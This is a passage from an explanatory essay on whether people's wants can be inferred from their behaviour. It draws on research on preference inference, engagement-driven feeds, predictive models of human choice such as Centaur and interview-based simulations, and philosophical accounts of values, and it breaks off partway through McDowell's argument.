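Ana has an early shift, but at a quarter past midnight she is lying in bed watching short videos on her phone. She swipes to the next one. What does she want?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's goal by scoring each action in each situation. The planner is a rule for turning any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An explanation fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly what the person does.

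| Score for another video | Score for sleep | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher score | Watches another video |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower score | Watches another video |
| 0 | 0 | Swipes, whatever the scores are | Watches another video |

In the top row, Ana loves videos and is good at getting what she wants. In the middle row, she wants sleep and is as bad as possible at getting it. In the bottom row, she has no goal and acts from habit.

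We can extend each row to Ana's whole life. For the top row, we give a score of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that *any* goal is compatible with *any* behaviour, given the right planner. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the goal and produces the behaviour. Their result holds even if the observer already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data wouldn't help, although it did with the café customer. Someone who tried to help Ana on this evidence alone couldn't rule out serving her goals at least half as badly as possible.

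Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle fails when we infer wants from behaviour. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any explanation that fits lets us compute Ana's behaviour, by running the planner on the goal. So it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
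2. Each row of the table adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. For the bottom row, we only need to add "whatever the goal is".
3. So these three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. We can also reverse both the goal and the planner of any explanation, and get the same behaviour with hardly any extra complexity. So simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

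Most people would give a fourth explanation, that Ana wants to sleep but gives too much weight to immediate pleasure. Suppose another video is worth 2 units of enjoyment now and will take 5 units of energy from her tomorrow. If she gives tomorrow only 0.3 of the weight it deserves, the loss feels like 1.5 units, so she swipes. To state this explanation in full, we would need numbers for this bias and each of her other biases, in every situation where they affect her. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect any realistic explanation to be more complex than the three in the table.

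They argue for this last claim but don't prove it. Even if it were false, the realistic explanation would only tie with the silly ones. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but doing so would require already knowing which explanation was right.

### What has to be assumed

A philosopher might reject the middle row. If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, someone who always avoids sleep doesn't desire it. This is a good objection, but it depends on a theory of desire that we didn't get from watching Ana. It also doesn't help us decide whether Ana would rather watch videos than sleep or is just weak-willed at midnight.

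Further behaviour seems to help with that. Suppose that at noon Ana sets her phone to lock at midnight. The video and the tiredness are both in the future, so she discounts them equally, and tiredness of 5 outweighs pleasure of 2. At midnight only the tiredness is still in the future. If she then overrides the lock, she must be giving tomorrow less than 0.4 of its proper weight, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. Her two choices give us both a goal and a measure of her bias.

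But this inference assumes that the enjoyment and the cost matter to her as much at midnight as at noon. If her goals change with the hour, she may have pursued each of them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational way to pursue one. Modellers also assume, as economists do when modelling inconsistent choices, that people usually choose the best option but make random errors. Some programs estimate people's biases together with their preferences, but a programmer first has to decide which biases to look for.

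Armstrong and Mindermann think these assumptions come from human judgement. Every day, people work out what others want and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. But their agreement is far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational. Anyone who models Ana's wants has to take a side in some of these disagreements.

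Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would still have to interpret what we found. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She might want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The same call fits both wanting to win and wanting to lose. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it used her cards or Bob's manner. But we would still need to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and working that out for a human brain also requires interpretation.

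We still have good reason to think Ana would like some sleep, because we have plenty of evidence about tired people and most of us have been tired ourselves. But that evidence includes what people say the next morning, and we have to assume that their regrets are a better guide to what they wanted than what they did on their phones the night before.

### The chips and the salad

Social media companies face Ana's problem on an enormous scale, and they usually solve it by assuming that people want what they engage with. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes chips, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill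 it.

Their model treats a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one (system 1) and a reflective one (system 2). It works as follows.

- After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive system takes over and she goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.
- There is a probability q that the reflective system still wants more after each item, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
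- Each item that the reflective system wants is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing, such as sleeping.
- Once the reflective system has had enough, the impulsive system keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average.
- The reflective system foresees this, and doesn't open the app at all if it expects to lose by doing so.

While she uses the app, the averages are therefore

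items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose Ana's reflective system wants 5 videos a night (q = 0.8), each worth 2, and her time is worth 1 per video.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, she watches more and benefits less. Her viewing peaks at 10 videos a night, when p is 5/6, and at that point her net benefit is zero. When p is 0.9, she would lose 4 by opening the app, so she deletes it. The company sees her viewing rise steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, viewing always peaks where the net benefit is zero.

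Now suppose the company makes the videos better, so that her reflective system wants 10 of them (q = 0.9) and they aren't moreish at all. She again watches 10 videos, but her net benefit is 10. Someone who saw only the length of her sessions couldn't tell this case from the one where she gets nothing.

Moreish videos can also be more worth watching. If v rises by 0.8 times p in the original example, Ana's net benefit peaks at 6, when moreishness is 0.5. Engagement can be misleading even without impulse, as when someone sits through a series of long instructional videos because nobody showed her the short one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is close to best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

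Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use surveys to find out which situation they are in. If Ana honestly says she wants to watch 5 videos a night and the company sees her watch 9, the extra 4 imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.8. The company could not have worked this out from viewing data alone, however much it had. But Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume, as they openly state, that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual ones. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It is plausible for chips at a party, but less so for someone who tells a survey that she wants documentaries because she thinks she ought to, and who is happier watching comedies. Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent also apply, since Ana may have no settled number of videos in mind until someone asks.

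### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users said. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The researchers collected their data slightly earlier, between 11 and 27 February, from 806 users in the United States. Some took part more than once, so there were 1,730 sets of responses.

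A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

| Average score | Chosen by the algorithm | Newest first |
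|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.526 | 0.507 |
| Political tweets | 0.465 | 0.519 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first. Yet users barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political tweets less. These differences are small on a scale from −1 to 1, so they don't show that the algorithm mostly gave people things they didn't want. Its effect on tone was larger. Authors expressed more anger in the tweets it chose (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

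Milli and colleagues also built each person a timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they said they most wanted. These timelines were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. If people still want to read attacks on their opponents after reflecting, the impulsive system doesn't cause all of the hostility online.

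The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets are a small pool to choose from. A deeper problem is that ticking "no" under an angry tweet is also behaviour. It could express a considered preference or embarrassment about enjoying a fight, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Later research has found wider gaps between stated and revealed preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly generated feeds did. They also contained a similar amount of news from the other political side, so following people's stated wishes need not shut it out. But the participants were arranging feeds for researchers, which is different from reading them every day.

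The way researchers ask people what they want also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wants 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. When they specified their wants through a structured manual procedure instead, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from no preference.

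We also can't assume that existing feeds maximise engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Overall, the alternatives reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit, as we would expect if those companies had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. On X, they increased it. So even if people want whatever keeps them on a site, we can't conclude that X was giving it to them. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month comparison of engagement-based, chronological and diversified feeds. It reports that people enjoyed the platform as much when researchers reduced the influence of its most extreme users.

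*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to each user. During the week of the campaign, total use rose by about 2 per cent and night use by nearly 15 per cent. These figures don't show whether people found more videos worth staying up for or only found it harder to stop.

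## Models that predict choices from data

A company can predict which video Ana will watch next on its platform without knowing what she wants. Researchers have built models that similarly predict how people choose between gambles, answer surveys and respond to moral dilemmas, and some of these models predict people better than the theories psychologists and economists wrote by hand. To judge whether a model that predicted all of Ana's choices would have captured what she wants, we need to know how much of human choice anyone can predict and what the successful models have learned.

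### How much there is to predict

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that an accuracy figure means little on its own. Someone who predicts the direction of a share price correctly 55 per cent of the time is doing very well, but the same score for the movements of the planets would be dismal. They therefore measure how much of the *predictable* variation a theory accounts for. They call this share the theory's completeness, which has nothing to do with the completeness axiom of utility theory. The formula is

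completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best),

where E_naive is the average error of some simple rule, E_theory is the theory's average error, and E_best is the smallest average error anyone could achieve with the same information.

Suppose Ana and a colleague each name the smallest certain payment they would take instead of a gamble. For a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing, Ana says $6 and her colleague says $10. For a 10 per cent chance of $20, Ana says $2 and her colleague says $6. The simple rule predicts the average payout of each gamble, $10 and $2, and has an average squared error of 8. Without knowing who is answering, the best possible prediction is the mean answer for each gamble, $8 and $4, which has an average squared error of 4. A theory that predicts $9 and $3 has an average squared error of 5, so its completeness is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4), or 75 per cent.

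Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers of this kind from 179 students in Zurich, covering 50 gambles. To estimate the lowest possible error, they made a lookup table of the average answer to each gamble and tested it on answers they had held back.

| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
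| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory did much better because it allows for people treating chances as larger or smaller than they are. By Fudenberg and colleagues' estimates, a 50 per cent chance of a gamble's first prize counts as about 33 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as about 61 per cent. In both theories, the estimated value of money was almost proportional to its amount, so differences in how they value money explain hardly any of prospect theory's advantage.

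A score of 95 per cent also leaves most of the error in place, because the students disagreed with each other. The lookup table predicts the average student, so whatever is particular to Ana counts as noise. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles and tested the groups on the others, the best achievable error fell to 55.45. Some of the variation that had looked unpredictable could therefore be predicted from a student's other answers.

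The score also depends on the task. When people tried to make up random sequences of coin tosses, the best theory was only 14 per cent complete. A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything, and Fudenberg and colleagues did not rule this out for prospect theory. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a theory fits artificial data. If a theory fits artificial data as well as real data, its success with real people is less impressive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead proposes a version of completeness that lowers a theory's score if it also permits many bad predictions.

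### Letting a program find the theory

A lookup table works only for gambles that people have already answered questions about. To predict choices between new gambles, researchers turned to machine learning. In one prediction competition, fairly generic programs trained on just 210 pairs of gambles beat psychological theories, according to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021). *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) argued that a shortage of data still limited such programs because people's choices are so noisy. It presented more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems.

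In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used a data set on this scale to search for theories. They fixed the general form of a theory, such as expected utility theory, and used a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to find the utility function that best fitted the choices. They then loosened the form step by step to see which assumptions reduced accuracy. They recovered earlier discoveries such as prospect theory, but in the most accurate model, how people value money and treat probabilities could vary with the gambles on offer. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find one fixed utility function, because the value of $10 would then depend on the other options.

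Such models can be small. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used data from the same project to search automatically for short formulas. A compact version of prospect theory predicted preferences with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.33 per cent for a neural network version.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict far more than choices between gambles. They collected records of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, options, responses and results. They then further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses, and called the resulting model Centaur.

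To test it, they held back a tenth of the participants, and also tried it on experiments that were missing from the training data. The percentages below are the probabilities that each model gave, on average, to what people actually did. (They are geometric averages, converted from the scores that Binz and colleagues report.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
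| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The data in the second row come from an earlier study that replaced the usual story about spaceships searching for treasure with one about magic carpets, and Centaur still had an advantage. It also did well on six other kinds of experiment outside its training data, including tests of moral decision-making and economic games.

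The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each individual, whereas this comparison used the same settings for everyone.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a response, rather than on understanding the task. They tested it on the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J". When they deleted everything except the participants' responses, it still did better on two of the four.

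The "J" test seems the least damaging of these, because the rest of the transcript plainly showed a person giving other answers, and a sensible observer would also have ignored the instruction to always answer "J". The result with only the string of letters is hard to explain away, because a program given neither the options nor what happened after each choice has no information about what anyone wanted from them. But Centaur did predict better with the full text, so superficial patterns can't fully explain its predictions.

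Namazova and colleagues make a different criticism, that a model can predict a person's next choice well and still not behave like that person when it chooses by itself. This matters more for the link between predicting and wanting. In a typical experiment, one of two buttons pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and halfway through they swap. Suppose Ana presses the left button 55 times, notices the change and presses the right one 45 times. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice gets 98 of her last 99 choices right. But if the rule plays by itself, it presses whichever button it started with forever, because it ignores the payouts that Ana was responding to.

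When the researchers let Centaur play by itself in this way, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately, but its behaviour after the swap looked more natural. For this task, the researchers had measured prediction against simulated players rather than people. In a second task, where they used human data, Centaur predicted about as well as a specialised model. People explore more in that task when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the same task, in which Centaur scored about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree. The two teams analysed different features of its play, so both could be right.

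Some psychologists object that even perfect imitation would explain nothing. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human minds. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. Someone who only needs forecasts can accept these objections and still use Centaur. Accurate models can also be readable. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a program called GeCCo has written readable models, as computer code, that match or beat Centaur.

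Binz and colleagues also had little information about how participants differed in age, personality or circumstances. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a successor to their data set. The new data set covers 208,021 participants and includes details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

### Simulating a particular person

Other researchers model individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games. The researchers gave a language model one person's interview and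 told it to answer as that person.

The 2024 version of the study became known for showing that agents built from interviews reproduce people's attitudes much better than agents built from demographic facts, and *InterviewSim* (2026) summarises it this way. The current version uses a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

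| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, whoever is asked | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Fudenberg and colleagues' formula measures how much of the possible improvement over a simple rule a model achieves. If we treat the most common answer as the simple rule and the person's own consistency as the limit, demographic facts achieve 5 per cent of the possible improvement, the interview 50 per cent, and the interview and survey answers together 67 per cent. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which makes the best simulation appear 92 per cent as good as the person herself, because a model that ignores her entirely would score 75 per cent by that method.

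Even 67 per cent is probably too generous, because a model can predict a person's answers more reliably than she repeats them. Someone who gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86 per cent of the time, as people did with the disputed kidney patients, will give matching answers only about 76 per cent of the time when asked twice. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 86 per cent of the time.

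The results were very different for the games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share and whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given both the interview and the survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, and the correlation between the two occasions was 0.90, so people did have stable tendencies that a model could have predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, without showing how these translate into action when money or reputation is at stake. Ana's simulation may correctly predict that she would say she cares about fairness, but fail to predict how much money she would share.

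Accuracy about a person also differs from accuracy about a group. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 100 nurses prefer day shifts. A model that predicts "days" for everyone is right about 60 nurses but makes the staff look unanimous. A model that assigns "days" to 60 nurses at random gets the hospital's totals exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 nurses (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A manager can use the second model to plan the rota, but it would be a poor way to choose a particular nurse's shifts.

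In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with simulations of them, often called "digital twins", in 19 studies. Although they had built the twins from extensive data about each person, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Park and colleagues confirmed a related finding, that simulations built from demographic facts agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time but with a simulation that had no information about that person 75 per cent of the time. When the simulations also had the person's interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time.

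Results for groups are also mixed. Simulated answers had 87 per cent of the spread of real answers with the fuller information, up from 70 per cent with demographic facts. In the five experiments, the simulations were good at distinguishing large effects from small ones, but they typically exaggerated the size of the effects almost fivefold. *BehaviorBench* (2026) now ranks models separately on predicting individuals and on predicting distributions of answers, which should make it harder to present success at one as success at the other.

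### Models of moral choice

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, people most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

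The visitors had chosen to take part, and they had to pick who would die. Their decisions also don't reveal their reasons. One person may spare a child over an old man because the child has more years left, and another because the old man has already had his chance at life. A model based on either reason could predict the same choices on the website. But if the child were terminally ill and had less time left than the old man, the first reason would favour sparing the man, while the second would still favour sparing the child.

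Rachel Freedman and colleagues took the further step of using such choices in an algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often finds several equally large ones. In work published in 2020, Freedman and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They estimated a weight w for each type of patient so that

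P(choosing A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)),

and let the algorithm use the weights to choose among the largest sets of swaps.

If one type of patient has a weight of 1 and another has 0.25, the formula predicts that people will choose the first type 80 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that anybody thinks the first patient's life is worth four times as much, because the same weights would result if 80 per cent of people always favoured the first patient very slightly and the rest always favoured the second. Using the weights only to break ties limits the harm from misreading them, since they can then never reduce the number of transplants.

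To find out what such models miss, Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Participants weighed the same facts about patients differently. They also used different methods to decide, often using shortcuts to simplify complicated comparisons. Some changed their opinions, and some were unsure of their decisions, for instance because they thought they lacked relevant information.

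A modeller can deal with several of these problems by estimating separate weights for each person, replacing the weighted sum with a rule such as "compare waiting times first", and letting people answer "I don't know". It is harder to model someone who wants to ask why a patient drinks before deciding, because a model that contains only the amount he drinks can't use the answer. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common such people are, but they do provide evidence about people's reasons, which millions of recorded choices between two imaginary patients may not.

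### From prediction to capture

The case for saying that a successful predictor has captured someone's wants goes roughly as follows.

1. The model predicts a person's choices about as well as anyone could.
2. Her wants, together with her beliefs, produce her choices.
3. A model that predicts the choices so well must therefore contain an accurate account of the wants.
4. So the model has captured what she wants.

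No model yet meets the first condition for a whole life, but the third step is the weak one. The rule that Ana will press the same button again predicts nearly all her choices, but it contains nothing about money, which is what she wanted. Even a model that represents wants may get them wrong, because any pattern of choices is compatible with many different goals.

Suppose two models fit everything Ana has done so far. In one, she turns down work abroad because she wants to be with her parents, and in the other because she dreads her brother's reproaches. Both predict that she will take the nursing job. But if her brother rang and urged her to go abroad, only the second model would predict that she changes her mind. A friend advising her would need to know which model is right, and couldn't find out from her past choices.

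Sometimes two accounts make the same predictions even about new cases. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler strategy missed, and arrived at a readable formula that fitted as well as Centaur did. It averages two rules of thumb, counting the experts in favour and following the most reliable expert. They conclude that people combine such rules rather than weighting each rating by the expert's reliability and adding up the results.

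The first rule amounts to giving all four experts a weight of 1, and the second is represented by weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two sets equally gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Under this representation, someone who mixes the two rules of thumb would make the same choices with the same probabilities as someone who carefully weighs all four experts using those averages, whatever products we showed them.

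In *Is Humanity an Engineering Problem?* (2026), the political scientist José Marichal argues that algorithms interfere with people's ends by anticipating their desires, perhaps before they know those desires themselves. He draws from Kant the Enlightenment view that people are ends in themselves and should be able to reflect on their condition and change it. He objects to the view that predicting people only takes enough data, storage and computing power, and that even eccentric people, though harder to predict, will eventually be predictable. If that were right, he writes, human beings would be an engineering problem. He also thinks that relying on systems nobody can explain puts prediction ahead of understanding.

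Someone who builds predictive models can reply that prediction is the strictest test. After Ana has chosen, it is easy to invent a flattering or profound account of what she wants. People even give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as the experiments with switched photographs showed. But when a model is used to predict the choices of people who were not in its data, anyone can check whether the predictions were right. Critics who say that such a model leaves out what matters most should be able to name a choice that it will get wrong.

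This is a good reply to anyone who claims that people are too deep for science. It doesn't fully answer Marichal, because part of his objection is about how we treat people we can predict. A surgeon may be certain that her patient will agree to an operation, but she still has to ask him because the decision is his.

How strict the test is also depends on what the model has to predict. Forecasting the next choice from the last fifty is a weak test, as the repeated button presses show. It is much harder to predict what Ana would do if her brother changed his mind, if her parents recovered, or if she learned that the orchestra was about to close. A model that got all of these right would have largely separated her reasons from her habits. If desiring something is just being disposed to act in certain ways, it would be hard to say what the model had missed about her desires. But if desiring the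 cello post is partly a matter of it seeming good to her, two people could share all those dispositions and still want different things.

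## Whether values reduce to preferences or rules

A model that ranks Ana's two jobs doesn't show whether she would stay at home out of loyalty, which is one of her values, or to avoid her brother's reproaches, which is not. Some philosophers think such a model leaves out values because people use their values to judge their own desires. Others think applying a value well is a skill nobody could write down as a formula.

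### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. He compared three drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. Another is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. All three take the drug, so we can't distinguish them by what they take.

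A modeller can respond by adding preferences about preferences, which lets mathematics represent second-order desires without much trouble. In the 1970s Amartya Sen proposed ranking a person's possible rankings. The smoker has two options tonight, so there are two strict rankings, one with smoking on top and one with abstaining on top. She has the first but would rather have the second. The unwilling addict is like her, the willing addict would rather keep the ranking he has, and the wanton has no preference between the two rankings. Ten options would allow 3,628,800 rankings, but the modeller only needs the few that the person has a view about.

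Second-order desires may not be values, though. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, and it is unclear why it should have more authority than the rest. For example, a woman whose parents taught her that music was sinful might no longer believe it, but still be so embarrassed by her love of the piano that she wishes it would go away. She values the piano, and her second-order desire is left over from childhood. Appealing to third-order desires wouldn't help, because a desire at any level could be left over in the same way.

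### Strong evaluation

In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways people judge their desires. Someone who picks one of two holidays because she can't afford both doesn't think less of the desire she gives up. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desire itself as better or worse in kind, for example as courageous or cowardly, generous or petty.

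Suppose Ana has taken the nursing job and wishes she could stop longing for the orchestra. She might wish this only because the longing makes her shifts miserable, or because she has come to see it as vanity. Her second-order preference is the same in both cases, but she makes a strong evaluation only when she judges the longing to be vanity.

A modeller could still separate the two by asking whether she would want to lose the longing if she could have both jobs. She would happily keep it if her only objection were that it spoiled her shifts, but she would still want to be rid of it if she thought it vain. With enough such questions, a model of preferences can distinguish many strong evaluations from mere annoyance.

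But the modeller has to know which questions to ask. To find out whether Ana condemns her longing as vain or as childish, we might ask whether she would mind longing to play with no audience. Only someone who already understands vanity would think of that question. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the same is true of integrity. We could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and we have to understand integrity already to pick the few that reveal it, such as truthfulness against kindness. They add that economists who try to correct people's preferences also rely on outside judgements, for instance about what counts as full information.

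This is a strong point about how anyone could build the model, but a weaker argument that the finished model would leave values out. If we had Ana's answer to every such question under every imaginable condition, we would know a great deal about her contempt for vanity, though we might still not know her reason for it.

### Interpretations that change what they interpret

Taylor also holds that people are self-interpreting animals, meaning that how they interpret themselves partly makes them what they are. A geologist's theory doesn't change the rock it describes. But if Ana comes to see her longing as a way of running from her parents' illness, she may feel shame where she used to feel excitement, and in Taylor's view she then has a different longing. She still can't be whatever she likes, because an interpretation can be shallow or self-deceived.

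A modeller can let Ana's utilities depend on how she interprets her longing. Suppose nursing has a utility of 0.6 either way, while the cello post has a utility of 0.9 if she sees her longing as a calling and 0.4 if she sees it as an escape. The modeller could also estimate how likely she is to move from one view to the other.

Such a model can't include an interpretation that Ana will first think of next spring, but nobody else could foresee it either. A more serious problem is that the model treats all changes of interpretation alike. Ana might see through a self-deception, or a persuasive relative might talk her into one, and in both cases the model would lower the cello from 0.9 to 0.4. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to add a standard for better and worse interpretations. Her preferences can't supply that standard, because she is trying to find out what her longing is, not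 which interpretation she likes best.

Some experimental evidence supports part of Taylor's claim. People who accepted a switched photograph as their own choice tended to choose that face later, so a false belief about what one wants can change what one wants. It would be much harder to test whether some interpretations of a longing are truer than others.

In The New Republic, the critic Leon Wieseltier uses a looser version of the idea to attack the "datafication" of feeling. He had overheard a young man call the news that a woman loved him "an important data point", and had found a scientific paper that modeled grief mathematically and defined it as dissatisfaction. He objects that people have mixed feelings, which their choices express only crudely. For example, he says he has never voted wholeheartedly in a general election.

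Mixed feelings are the easier problem for a modeller, since a set of utility functions can represent a voter who is torn. Wieseltier also calls people self-interpreting, but he takes this to mean that they deceive themselves and each other. That makes the data inaccurate but doesn't change what the data are about. His example of grief is more troubling, because a scale of dissatisfaction can score both a widow and a diner with cold soup, and even a more accurate score for the widow wouldn't describe her grief.

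### Rules that run out

*The Nicomachean Ethics of Aristotle*, which D. P. Chase translated in the nineteenth century, opens with a very old version of the argument against formulas. Aristotle writes that we should expect only as much exactness as a subject allows. He thinks it would be as absurd to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept mere persuasion from a mathematician. Ethics allows little exactness because even good things harm some people, as when wealth ruins them or courage gets them killed. He therefore accepts ethical conclusions that hold only roughly and in outline.

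Rules of conduct that have exceptions can still be modelled mathematically. J. A. Smith warns in his introduction to Aristotle's *Ethics* that we must not look for "a mathematics of conduct", but he also says that practical rules state probabilities, which statisticians model. To rule out formulas altogether, a critic has to argue that the exceptions follow no further formula.

The philosopher John McDowell, who draws heavily on Aristotle, tried to do this in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). His argument runs roughly as follows.

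1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires. This isn't luck, so she must be sensitive to what situations require of her, and that sensitivity is a kind of knowledge.
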